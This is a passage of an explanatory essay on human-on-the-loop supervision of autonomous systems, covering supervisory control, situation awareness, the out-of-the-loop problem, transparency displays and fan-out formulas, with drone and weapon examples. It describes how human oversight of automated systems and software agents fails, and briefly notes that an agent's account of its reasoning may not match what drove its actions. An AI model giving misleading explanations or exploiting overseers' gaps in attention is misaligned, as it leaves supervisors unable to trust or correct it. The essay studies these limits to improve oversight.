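# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous systems: what the operator knows, can do and can share with the machine

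## What it means for a person to be "on the loop"

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts without waiting for approval while a person, the operator, monitors it and can stop or redirect it. This falls between human-in-the-loop control, where the machine waits for a person's approval before each action of a given kind, and human-out-of-the-loop operation, where the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. Engineers and military planners use these terms for air-defence weapons, unmanned aircraft, driverless vehicles and, more recently, software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks by themselves. How much protection the operator offers depends on what her screen shows and on whether a stop command still works by the time she sends it.

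### The cycle and the person's place in it

The loop is a control cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again to detect what its action changed. In *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, Nahavandi (2017) divides an autonomous robot into units that match these steps: one for sensing and perception, one for control and decision-making, and one for execution. He also connects the cycle to the "observe, orient, decide, act" (OODA) loop, which the American strategist John Boyd devised for military pilots who had to decide faster and more accurately than their opponents.

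In an invented example, a patrol drone circles the fence of an industrial site. Its camera picks up what looks like smoke ahead, and its software computes a detour. If the operator is in the loop, the drone sends her the proposed detour and hovers until she approves it. If she is on the loop, the drone starts to fly the detour and shows her the new path, which she can cancel or redraw. If she is out of the loop, the drone flies the detour and she cannot stop it.

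Suppose she doesn't respond, because she is reading another screen or has stepped away. The first drone keeps hovering, while the second flies on as if she had agreed. The two arrangements differ mainly in this default, which is easy to miss in a demonstration because the operator is always paying attention. Neither default is safer in general, since a drone that hovers in smoke may crash and one that proceeds may fly low over a school. The designer has to ask whether an unwanted pause or an unwanted action would do more harm.

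*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes when each arrangement is suitable. Human approval suits discrete decisions with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person has time to evaluate the machine's recommendations. On-the-loop supervision suits cases where human decisions may come too slowly and not every decision needs approval. The machine acts independently while the operator receives status updates and gives guidance. Being out of the loop may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible.

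An operator on the loop who is too slow to approve each action may also be too slow to veto a particular one, so it helps to specify which decision she supervises. The drone corrects its rotor speeds many times a second, which is too fast for a person to monitor usefully. It changes its route perhaps a few times an hour, which a person can monitor quite well. The same operator can therefore be out of the loop for rotor speed, on the loop for the route and in the loop for a landing outside the fence. When someone calls the whole drone "human-on-the-loop", the term describes only one of these decisions, usually the one the speaker considers important.

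### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The arrangement is older than its current name. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and manipulators, with particular attention to how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. They called the human role in a semi-autonomous system supervisory control. Other researchers usually repeat Sheridan's 1992 definition, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) quote in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. Under that definition, one or more operators program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop through artificial effectors", meaning the motors, valves or arms with which it acts on the world.

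In Sheridan's description, the operator gives instructions occasionally but receives information continually, so an operator who can issue commands but sees nothing between them does not meet it. Sheridan took the term "supervisory control" from the way a human supervisor deals with subordinate staff.

Sheridan gave the supervisor five tasks, which usually follow one another in time:

- Plan: the drone's operator decides, before the flight, which parts of the fence matter and which neighbouring land is off limits.
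- Teach: she enters the route and the limits into the drone's computer.
- Monitor: she watches the flight for failures and for departures from the plan.
- Intervene: she takes over once the drone has reached its goal, or interrupts it in an emergency and gives it a new goal.
- Learn: she uses what happened to plan the next patrol better.

The phrase "on the loop" brings to mind only the third and fourth of these. It leaves out planning and teaching, which determine much of what can go wrong later. For example, if the operator has programmed the neighbouring school as a no-fly area, she does not need to notice a bad detour and cancel it within seconds.

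Engineers rank the many arrangements between manual control and full autonomy as levels of automation. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of the classic schemes and finds that the levels usually differ in sequence and initiative, meaning whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's contribution, and whether the machine needs a positive instruction or acts unless halted. A scale of this kind for the patrol drone could have six levels: the drone displays several detours; it recommends one; it flies the recommended one after the operator approves; it announces one and flies it after ten seconds (an invented figure) unless she objects; it flies one and informs her; it flies one and does not inform her. The operator moves from in the loop to on the loop at the fourth level, where the drone no longer needs her approval. The screens for the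 third and fourth levels could look almost identical, with the same map and the same dotted line, except that the button reads "approve" on one and "cancel" on the other.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that such scales rest on a misreading of Boyd, because they assume a single loop with people either inside or outside it and focus on who decides and who acts. Most of the complexity in Boyd's account lies in the "orient" step, where someone makes sense of what she has observed. The drone's operator may hold every veto on the scale and still not know that the smoke is steam from a kitchen vent. On this view, the well-known problems of supervisors, such as the loss of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what comes next), are largely failures of orientation, which a scale that ranks only decisions and actions cannot record.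 That seems right, although the description can include this information and still cover the question of defaults.

### From an Air Force plan to a robotics term

An early official use of the phrase appears in the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), dated 18 May of that year. The Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff approved the plan on 23 June, according to the Air Force news release *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). One of the plan's ten assumptions is that robust command and control makes supervisory control of unmanned aircraft possible, and the planners gloss this in brackets as "man on the loop". Their quotation marks don't show whether they coined the phrase or borrowed it, but they meant by it what Sheridan had meant by supervisory control.

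The planners predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring "the execution of certain decisions", instead of in it, because they expected machines to complete the OODA loop in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047, reducing it to a direct step from perceiving to acting. They also wanted people to be able to override a system, or change its level of autonomy, instantly during a mission. These goals are only partly compatible, because nobody can veto a decision that takes a nanosecond before the machine has made it. The operator can override only the execution, and only if it lasts long enough, as a flight to a distant target does and the firing of a gun may not. The planners left the question of lethal decisions by machines to political and military leaders. The later US directive on autonomous weapons has a separate category for weapons under an operator's supervision.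 The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) has since superseded the plan.

By 2017 the expression had moved into general robotics. Nahavandi wrote that on-the-loop systems were increasingly replacing in-the-loop ones. He defined on-the-loop systems as machines that can perform a function completely without help while a human monitors them and can override them if they fail. His main concern was trust, which he presented as a framework of human, machine and environment, with collaboration, context and limitations among the links between them. Unlike a picture of a loop, the framework gives the surroundings as much weight as the operator. Collaboration, as he describes it, lets a person learn why the machine did something as well as what it did. Supervisors may also constrain a machine and relax the constraints as their confidence grows, provided that the machine's verified trustworthiness grows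 too. For the patrol drone, this might mean that the operator approves every detour in the first month and only supervises them in the second, which would move her from in the loop to on it without any change to the aircraft.

### One system in several categories

Nahavandi gives two air-defence weapons as examples. He classes Patriot, a Raytheon missile system, as in the loop because it can select a target according to human-defined rules but does not engage it until an operator confirms. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. Once someone has activated it, it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats by itself, and Nahavandi classes it as on the loop, with a supervisor who has an abort button.

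The same system can fit either label, depending on how its crew operates it. A chapter in *Human Performance Challenges for the Future Force* (2018) discusses Patriot after the 2003 Iraq war, in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. It describes people as remaining "on the control loop" to verify that the machine's performance matches human intent, and calls this demand unrealistic in many situations, including Patriot's, because humans monitor complex processes very poorly. Verifying a machine's performance is a different job from confirming an engagement. A crew that must confirm every launch is in the loop, while a crew using the same equipment would be on the loop if the battery fired unless someone stopped it. Nahavandi's classification is therefore best read as describing one way to operate Patriot.

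Phalanx also fits more than one category. A person must activate the gun, as with an in-the-loop system, but after that it engages targets unless someone aborts. If nobody is at the abort button, or if pressing it would come too late to stop a given engagement, the human is out of the loop for that engagement. Nahavandi partly acknowledges this when he writes that on-the-loop systems can be fully autonomous if their supervisors let them carry out a task alone. His category therefore depends partly on what the supervisor does during the task.

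Sometimes the mode changes without anyone choosing it. The US Air Force planners warned that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" that a message sent over a communications link will arrive. When the patrol drone loses its link, an on-the-loop operator is immediately out of the loop and the drone continues its detour, whereas a drone that needs her approval keeps hovering. Unless the designer has written a separate rule for a lost link, the drone does what it would do if the operator stayed silent.

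A change of use can have the same effect. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety arrangements assume that someone on board can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. If the owner starts using it to send children to school, that assumption no longer holds, even though the software is the same. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions also needs somebody to notice that it has stopped, and there may be nobody inside during a delivery.

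A category such as "on the loop" therefore applies to a system in a particular mode, for a particular decision, with a particular person at the controls, so a manufacturer cannot assign one category to a product for all its uses.

### The quarrel over the metaphor

Wilson and colleagues go further and would use the metaphor much more sparingly, because it merges two different things. Someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague receives information but isn't normally expected to act on it. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to actuators, so something happens by default. A company that says it has a human "in the loop" can thus suggest that the person has control when it has only arranged for them to be informed. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, and extend the complaint to "on the loop", which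 usually means little more than that a person could intervene.

The objection has a geometrical part and a practical part, and only the practical part applies to the patrol drone. The geometrical part is that decision systems, such as software that recommends how urgently a hospital should treat a patient, contain no loop. Information arrives from many sources and a decision comes out, but the decision does not routinely travel back to each source. The authors say that robots are different, and they reproduce an early diagram of supervisory control by Sheridan as an example of a real loop with a human in it. The practical part is that "the operator is on the loop" leaves out what she sees and what her cancel button does.

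An argument about recommender systems, the software that picks films or songs for a user, supports the same conclusion. Rakova and Chowdhury used Sheridan's scheme to redraw the interaction between one user and such a system, first with the user as the supervisor and then with the model in that role. Both drawings were adequate. If either party can be drawn as the supervisor using the same arrows, a diagram of a loop does not establish who controls whom.

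Wilson and colleagues also see a legal motive for adding a nominal human reviewer. Certain protections in European data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a firm that adds such a reviewer may escape them. They also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. This is good evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve results, but weaker evidence about on-the-loop supervisors. Their value, if they have any, lies in a few interventions in rare emergencies, which average performance over ordinary cases may barely reflect.

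Manheim and Homewood divide supervision into control and oversight. Control takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the event or is a matter of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives for future prevention. They also describe active oversight, which links the two by having a person monitor the system in real time and intervene. They stress that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control.

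In the drone example, the operator oversees while she watches the map, and she controls when she presses "cancel" and the drone turns back. If she presses it after the drone has crossed the school grounds, or if the button only files a report, she has overseen a failure without controlling anything. A person on the loop has control only while her intervention can change the outcome, though her job title stays the same afterwards. Manheim and Homewood note that people sometimes use "human-on-the-loop" for fixing failures after someone has identified them, whereas Nahavandi, and Hobbs and Li, use it for supervising actions as they happen. A reader who finds the phrase in a contract therefore cannot assume that it means supervision in real time.

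The phrase can still be useful if three facts accompany it: what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond, what information she receives, and how long she has before an override stops working. Manheim and Homewood ask for more in their documentation template, including the risks that the supervision addresses, the conditions under which it is feasible, how it can fail and a plan for reviewing it. For the patrol drone, a minimal entry with invented numbers could read: "The drone changes its route without approval. It shows the operator the new path, the camera image that triggered it and the land underneath. She has twenty seconds to cancel before the drone leaves the site. If the link fails, it returns to the last route she approved." An outsider can test each of these statements. If one operator at a second site has to watch thirty of the same drones, twenty seconds may no longer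 be enough for her to find the right window on her screen, and the entry needs rewriting even though the aircraft and the label are the same.

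## What the operator can see and know

The operator of the patrol drone sees the fence only on a screen. Whatever appears there has passed through a camera, a program, a radio link and a display, and each stage drops or delays something. She therefore has to decide whether to cancel the detour using incomplete and slightly outdated information about the site.

### From the fence to the screen

The drone's camera records only what is in its field of view, at the resolution and wavelengths its makers chose. From a few hundred metres, kitchen steam and smoke may both show up as a grey smudge. A heat sensor might distinguish them, but if the drone doesn't carry one, no later stage can recover the difference.

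The drone's software then turns the image into a label ("smoke"), a position and a new route. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives smoke a 60 per cent chance and steam 35. If it sends only the label, the operator can't tell how uncertain it is. When software merges data from several sensors, the operator also can't tell from the merged picture which sensor contributed what. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an example from Lyons in which a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate emergency zones. If someone has compromised the ground sensors, the operator has reason to distrust the resulting map and take over only if they know how the robot combines its data.

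The radio link delays the picture and reduces its detail. In another invented calculation, recognition takes 0.4 seconds, compression and transmission 0.8 and drawing the image 0.3, so the picture is 1.5 seconds old when it appears. At ten metres a second, the drone has flown another fifteen metres by then, which matters a lot beside a power line but hardly at all over an open field. A link that stalls can be worse than one that lags, because a frozen picture of a quiet fence looks just like a live one unless the screen also shows the image's age.

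For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems about monitoring and intervention. They concluded that existing displays did not meet the needs of operators at the time, who mainly monitored vehicles and sensors. The displays were even less suited to future supervisors, who would need to monitor the goals and status of whole missions. They also describe a habit of reusing old display formats in new systems whether or not they fit the work. The interviews are old, and the experts were partly guessing about machines that did not yet exist, but the distinction between monitoring vehicles and monitoring missions is still useful. For example, a display can show a drone's battery voltage and camera angle accurately without showing whether the drone is covering the fence.

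### The world, the machine and the context

The operator may lack information about the world, such as whether the smudge is smoke or whether anyone is standing under the new route. Better sensors or a second viewpoint can often supply it. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory review (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes simulations in which operators looking for possible insurgent activity did distinctly better with video from both the ground and the air.

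The operator may instead understand her surroundings well enough but misunderstand the machine. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, listed the accident in slides from 2000 as a possible error of mode awareness. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The two settings share their digits, but the first gives a far steeper descent. If so, the pilots knew what descent they wanted but misunderstood what the autopilot was doing with the number they entered. Seeing the mountains more clearly would have helped only at the very end. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2016) likewise stresses that operators who manage several robots need to be aware of the software's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes as well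 as the surroundings.

The wider context is harder to show on a screen. For example, the image doesn't show that the kitchen vents steam at noon every day, that the school is holding a sports day, or that the last three smoke warnings at this corner were false. That information may be in a logbook, in a local rule about flying over crowds, or in the memory of a colleague whose shift has ended.

The drone may lack the same context, and the operator is often better placed to know it. Barnes, Chen and Hill expect a person to know more about political implications and changing strategic aims, and software to have precise methods for particular technical problems. They also warn that the software's model of the world may not match the operator's, so that it misinterprets her commands. If she has told the drone to avoid the school, it may avoid the buildings on its map but fly over the field that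 the school has borrowed for an afternoon sports day. The software has no record of the event, and the operator can't see the route the software has ruled out, so either would miss something alone.

### Situation awareness

Endsley's account of situation awareness divides what the operator has to do with incoming information into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For the patrol drone, perception is noticing the smudge and the new dotted line. Comprehension is realising that the smudge is steam and the line crosses the school's field. Projection is working out that the drone will reach the field in, say, forty seconds, while the children are still on it.

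A person can fail at any of the levels. She may miss the line because she is looking at another window, see it but not connect it with the sports day, or make the connection but underestimate the drone's speed. Supervisors depend heavily on projection because they have to stop the machine before the harm occurs. A display can report every event promptly and accurately and still leave all the projection to the person reading it.

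### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes an operator who monitors automation slow or wrong when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the underlying argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough, and the operator keeps the rest, including the cases the designers could not work out how to automate. The machine also does the routine work that would have given her practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate Bainbridge's result that the more the system can do, the less prepared the operator is when she has to intervene, and argue that it now applies to people who supervise software agents.

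Training can partly address this. A drone operator can stay in practice by flying simulated emergencies every month. But the simulator can only include emergencies that somebody thought of, and the drone's designers could often have programmed it to handle those.

Losing skill and losing awareness are different problems, although the experimental study *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* groups both as out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Better displays address only the loss of awareness. A good screen may help an operator who has lost track of the flight recover in a minute, but it won't restore the skills of an operator who hasn't flown by hand for two years.

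The best-known experiment on the loss of situation awareness under automation is Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, and then the expert system failed and participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked under automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Participants with intermediate levels of control kept more awareness than those under full automation.

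Such a result could arise because monitors lose vigilance or grow complacent, because they receive different feedback than people who do the task themselves, or because they process information passively when they no longer have to act on it. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. If they were right, an operator could watch the same complete map as a pilot and still understand less, because she never has to use it to choose a route.

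*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with staged failures. Awareness tended to rise with more automation. People recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them, though performance after a failure did not fall steadily from level to level. The matter is less settled than either this experiment or the previous one would suggest alone.

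In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to selecting and carrying out actions. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the outcome measured. A value of +1 means every step up in automation went with a step up in the measure, −1 means every step up went with a step down, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

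| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help when the machine worked and hurt when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to a taller tree having farther to fall. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, the amount of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with awareness, −0.84 with performance after the failure and 0 with workload, so participants lost awareness without their work getting easier.

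The average effect on awareness is less certain than the one on routine performance. Five of the eleven experiments showed a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two showed a gain, and the average was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, one-sided). The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three, although this did not seem to affect the results.

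Onnasch and colleagues base the most practical conclusion of their meta-analysis on six experiments in which automation went from helping people analyse a situation to helping them choose the action. This change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. If that holds, on-the-loop operators always face the worse condition, because the machines they supervise choose and carry out actions by definition. The figure deserves some suspicion, however, because the correlations for the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The idea is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris proposed about passive processing, but two experiments from one group cannot establish it.

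More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that studying their parts doesn't reveal. This is a fair warning against applying an experimental correlation to a control room, but a weaker reason to assume that control rooms don't have the problem, since operators there have longer quiet periods and see failures less often than students in an afternoon's experiment.

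Breakdowns in these experiments were also unusually easy to notice, because the automation stopped and the person had to take over. The patrol drone in the example is still flying smoothly when it heads for the school, so its operator has to notice the problem herself. That requires more awareness than taking over from automation that has stopped.

If passive processing is the cause, giving the operator something to decide should help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* describes a simulated flying task in which the computer located and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. But a pilot who must release the weapon is in the loop, so the arrangement improves awareness at the expense of the feature that makes on-the-loop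 supervision attractive. As a compromise, a designer might let the drone's operator make occasional decisions, such as where the next patrol should start, although the experiment did not test this.

A supervisor with a clear view may still not use it. The driver of a partly automated car sees the road directly, without a radio link. Yet in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier studies in which drivers looked away from the road markedly more often when the system was on. They call the literature mixed, including on whether supervising the car is less work than driving it.

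### Does showing more help?

Many designers respond by making the machine more transparent, which means showing the operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model divides this information into three levels, following Endsley's. Level 1 covers the machine's actions and plans, such as the drone's new path. Level 2 covers its reasoning, such as "smoke ahead". Level 3 covers its predicted outcomes, such as "over the school field in forty seconds, back on patrol in three minutes".

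*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the scheme with participants managing a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative, and the participant picked one. Each participant completed 24 missions: eight with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

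Performance rose with transparency. When participants could see the reasoning, they accepted bad recommendations less often and also rejected good ones less often, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Trust and perceived usability also rose. Workload and response time did not increase, whereas in earlier research additional information had improved performance but added work and slowed responses.

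This result may carry over only partly to a person on the loop. The agent made all its mistakes because it lacked context that the participants had just received. An explanation is especially useful in that situation, because the operator can compare the agent's reasons with what she knows and spot the omission. It would help less if the camera had misled both her and the agent. The participants also had to choose a plan in every mission, which puts them in the loop, and they met a bad recommendation every few minutes. A supervisor whose drone errs once a month might not read the same explanation when it appears on her screen.

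Mercado and colleagues included both predictions and uncertainty in the highest level of transparency, so their experiment could not show which of them produced the benefit. Barnes, Chen and Hill report a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues that tested them separately. Showing uncertainty improved participants' performance, most clearly by helping them reject a suggestion when the alternative was better, but did not significantly raise their trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found that uncertainty brought no further gain in trust, and that greater transparency did not necessarily increase workload. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a similar interface for unmanned vehicles, reports that performance improved but usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty. A designer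 who relied on a satisfaction survey might therefore remove information that helps operators catch errors.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. With a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, showing predictions improved situation awareness and trust, but showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement. Bhaskara's review of five studies from this line of research found that some transparency usually helped performance, that the highest level was not always the best, and that nobody could yet say how much to show. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, even though the research is built on that concept.

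### When more information gets in the way

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest example of additional information doing harm. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and watched for threats around their own. Their screen showed a map, two message windows and four camera views. From time to time a software agent suggested a different route, which they accepted or rejected. The researchers counted accepting a bad suggestion as a sign of complacency.

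In the first experiment, the map marked possible events on the current route but showed nothing about conditions on the proposed one. Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. When the agent added information that participants were unsure how to interpret, complacency returned, performance fell, and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. People who couldn't interpret the added information seem to have simply followed the agent's suggestions, which is a form of automation bias.

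For the second experiment, Wright and colleagues marked possible events on both routes. The agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. One explanation is that the reasoning had made up for missing facts about the alternative route, and lost its value once participants could see those facts. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. The second group coped well with a fuller map, so "too much information" is not quite the right diagnosis.

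An item of information helps the operator judge a recommendation only if it separates the cases in which the machine is right from those in which it is wrong. The error rate in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues gives odds of 3 to 5 that a recommendation is bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning "map does not include today's events" appears with 80 per cent of bad recommendations and 10 per cent of good ones. Because the warning is eight times as common with bad recommendations, seeing it raises the odds to 24 to 5, a probability of about 83 per cent. If the battery level is low in half of the bad cases and half of the good ones, knowing that it is low leaves the odds at 3 to 5, however accurate or interesting the reading may be.

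Reading the display also takes time. In the invented entry for the patrol drone, the operator had twenty seconds to cancel a detour. Suppose she needs six of those seconds to decide and press the button, and the screen shows twelve items that take two seconds each to read. She has time to read seven. If the decisive item is equally likely to be any of the twelve, she misses it five times in twelve, even though it is always on the screen. If the screen showed only four items, including the decisive one, she would always have time to read it. Adding useless items can therefore make her miss a useful one, however useful it is, and a designer who tests each item separately, with no time limit, will not discover this.

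An earlier set of convoy experiments gave similar results. Barnes and colleagues report that short text explanations helped operators avoid misusing the automation, and that superfluous information hurt their performance. They also describe a planning system for base defence that shows the operator a graphical comparison of the options, by fuel consumption, time to target and similar measures, instead of the planner's internal processing. She can judge the trade-off from this display, but she could not tell from it whether the planner had used an old map.

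Mitchell and colleagues think the same difficulty is more severe with software agents, whose plans and intermediate steps can pile up faster than a supervisor can read them. An agent's account of its reasoning may also not match what drove its actions, a problem that the experiments with vehicles mostly avoided. They argue a position and do not test a display, but this problem limits what transparency can offer. If the drone's screen gives "smoke" as the reason for a detour that the software made because of a faulty wind reading, a clearer explanation will only make the operator more confident in the wrong reason. She needs something to check the explanation against, such as the camera image or the wind at a nearby mast.

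For the patrol drone, a reasonable display might put the image next to a line that reads "smoke 60%, steam 35%; over school field in 40 s", with the ages of the image and map in the corner. The battery voltage could stay on another page until it is low enough to affect the flight. A layout that works for one operator may not work for another. In the convoy experiments, gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's own attention all affected how well people worked with the agent, and Barnes and colleagues conclude that training and displays should suit the individual. A site that tested its screen only on two keen young pilots would learn little about how well it works for night-shift operators.

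## How many systems one person can supervise

An operator who has twenty seconds to judge one patrol drone's detour will struggle to keep up if four drones change course in the same minute. Employers still have a strong reason to give her more drones, because one salary then covers more flying. Researchers have been trying to calculate how many drones one operator can supervise since at least the early 2000s, and the simplest method uses two numbers.

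### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring one system back to acceptable performance, including the time to work out what is wrong and send the command. Fan-out is the number of systems one operator can supervise at acceptable performance.

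Suppose that every drone in a fleet runs alone for NT and then needs IT of help. Its full cycle lasts NT + IT, and it takes up IT of the operator's time in each cycle. If she moves straight from one drone to the next, and no two need her at the same moment, the number she can fit into a cycle is:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each drone can run alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time). The cycle lasts 140 seconds, so the operator can supervise seven drones, a fan-out of 7. At any moment, the operator is helping one drone while six run alone. Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds with a more capable drone would raise the fan-out to 13, and so would halving the interaction time to 10 seconds with a clearer screen.

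Both numbers are hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving robots random starting points and goals and timing how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. The estimates were consistently too high because users redirected robots before they reached a dead end. Users also set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's trust as well as on the software. A drone that could safely fly alone for ten minutes has a neglect time of one minute if its operator checks it every minute. Olsen and Wood switched to timing how long a robot kept making progress after a command, whether or not anyone was watching it.

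They also divided interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. The first two should take longer as the fleet grows, so an interaction time measured with one drone underestimates the time needed with seven. Suppose, in the invented case, that each additional drone adds two seconds to every interaction. With six drones, an interaction takes 30 seconds and the formula gives a fan-out of 5, so six is too many. With five drones, it takes 28 seconds and the fan-out is about 5.3, so five is the most she can manage.

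A more direct method is to keep adding robots until the work stops improving. Olsen and Wood call that point the fan-out plateau, and found it laborious to measure because each fleet size needs many trials with many people. The plateau can also underestimate how many robots a person can supervise. If one drone can inspect a whole fence in time, a second adds nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare.

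### Systems that wait for help

The formula assumes that help begins the moment a drone needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for unmanned aerial vehicles. They added waiting time (WT), the time a vehicle spends below acceptable performance before the operator starts to help it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

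In the invented case, 20 seconds of waiting per cycle cuts the fan-out from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4, with the same drones and screen.

Vehicles wait for help either because the operator is busy or because she has not noticed the problem. If two drones need help at about the same time, one has to wait, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. In the other case, a drone is circling the wrong building and the operator is free to help, but nothing on her screen has caught her attention. More operators would shorten the queue, but they might not shorten the second kind of wait at all if each assumes that somebody else is watching that drone.

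The formula counts both the time before the operator notices a problem and the time a drone spends in a queue, but only the first uses up her time. Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of help in every 160-second cycle. If the operator sits idle for 20 seconds before she notices each problem, every problem takes 40 seconds of her time, and she can manage four drones. A drone in a queue is waiting because she is busy with another one, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. If the 20 seconds were spent in the queue instead, she could keep eight drones going, as long as that delay was acceptable. Adding queueing time to the denominator is best understood as a penalty for letting vehicles run badly. Cummings and Mitchell say that the formula sets an upper limit and does not predict an exact number.

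They then measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four aircraft on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three worked with a table of times and targets, three with a graphical timeline, and three with a timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. For the remaining three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which put these operators on the loop for those actions.

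Unnoticed problems caused the longest waits. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue, and made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. It fell least for people who only had to veto. Automating the arming and firing had saved them work, but they still failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

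The people who received recommendations did surprisingly badly. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft, and then had to make several difficult changes at once. Only three people used each display, so this result may reflect those individuals as much as the design, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the results generalise. The finding that unnoticed problems matter is easier to believe, because it fits the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris found under automation.

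### Predicting a team that does not exist yet

An average neglect time doesn't show how much neglect times vary. A drone that always needs help after two minutes is easier to plan for than one that sometimes needs it after ten seconds and sometimes after four minutes. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme replaced the averages with probabilities in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (around 2009). Their simulation models how a vehicle behaves while the operator attends to it, how it behaves while she doesn't, how long she takes to pick the next vehicle, and which one she picks. Each of these four parts draws on records of real people at work, so the model can include habits such as neglecting a stuck vehicle without anyone having to explain them.

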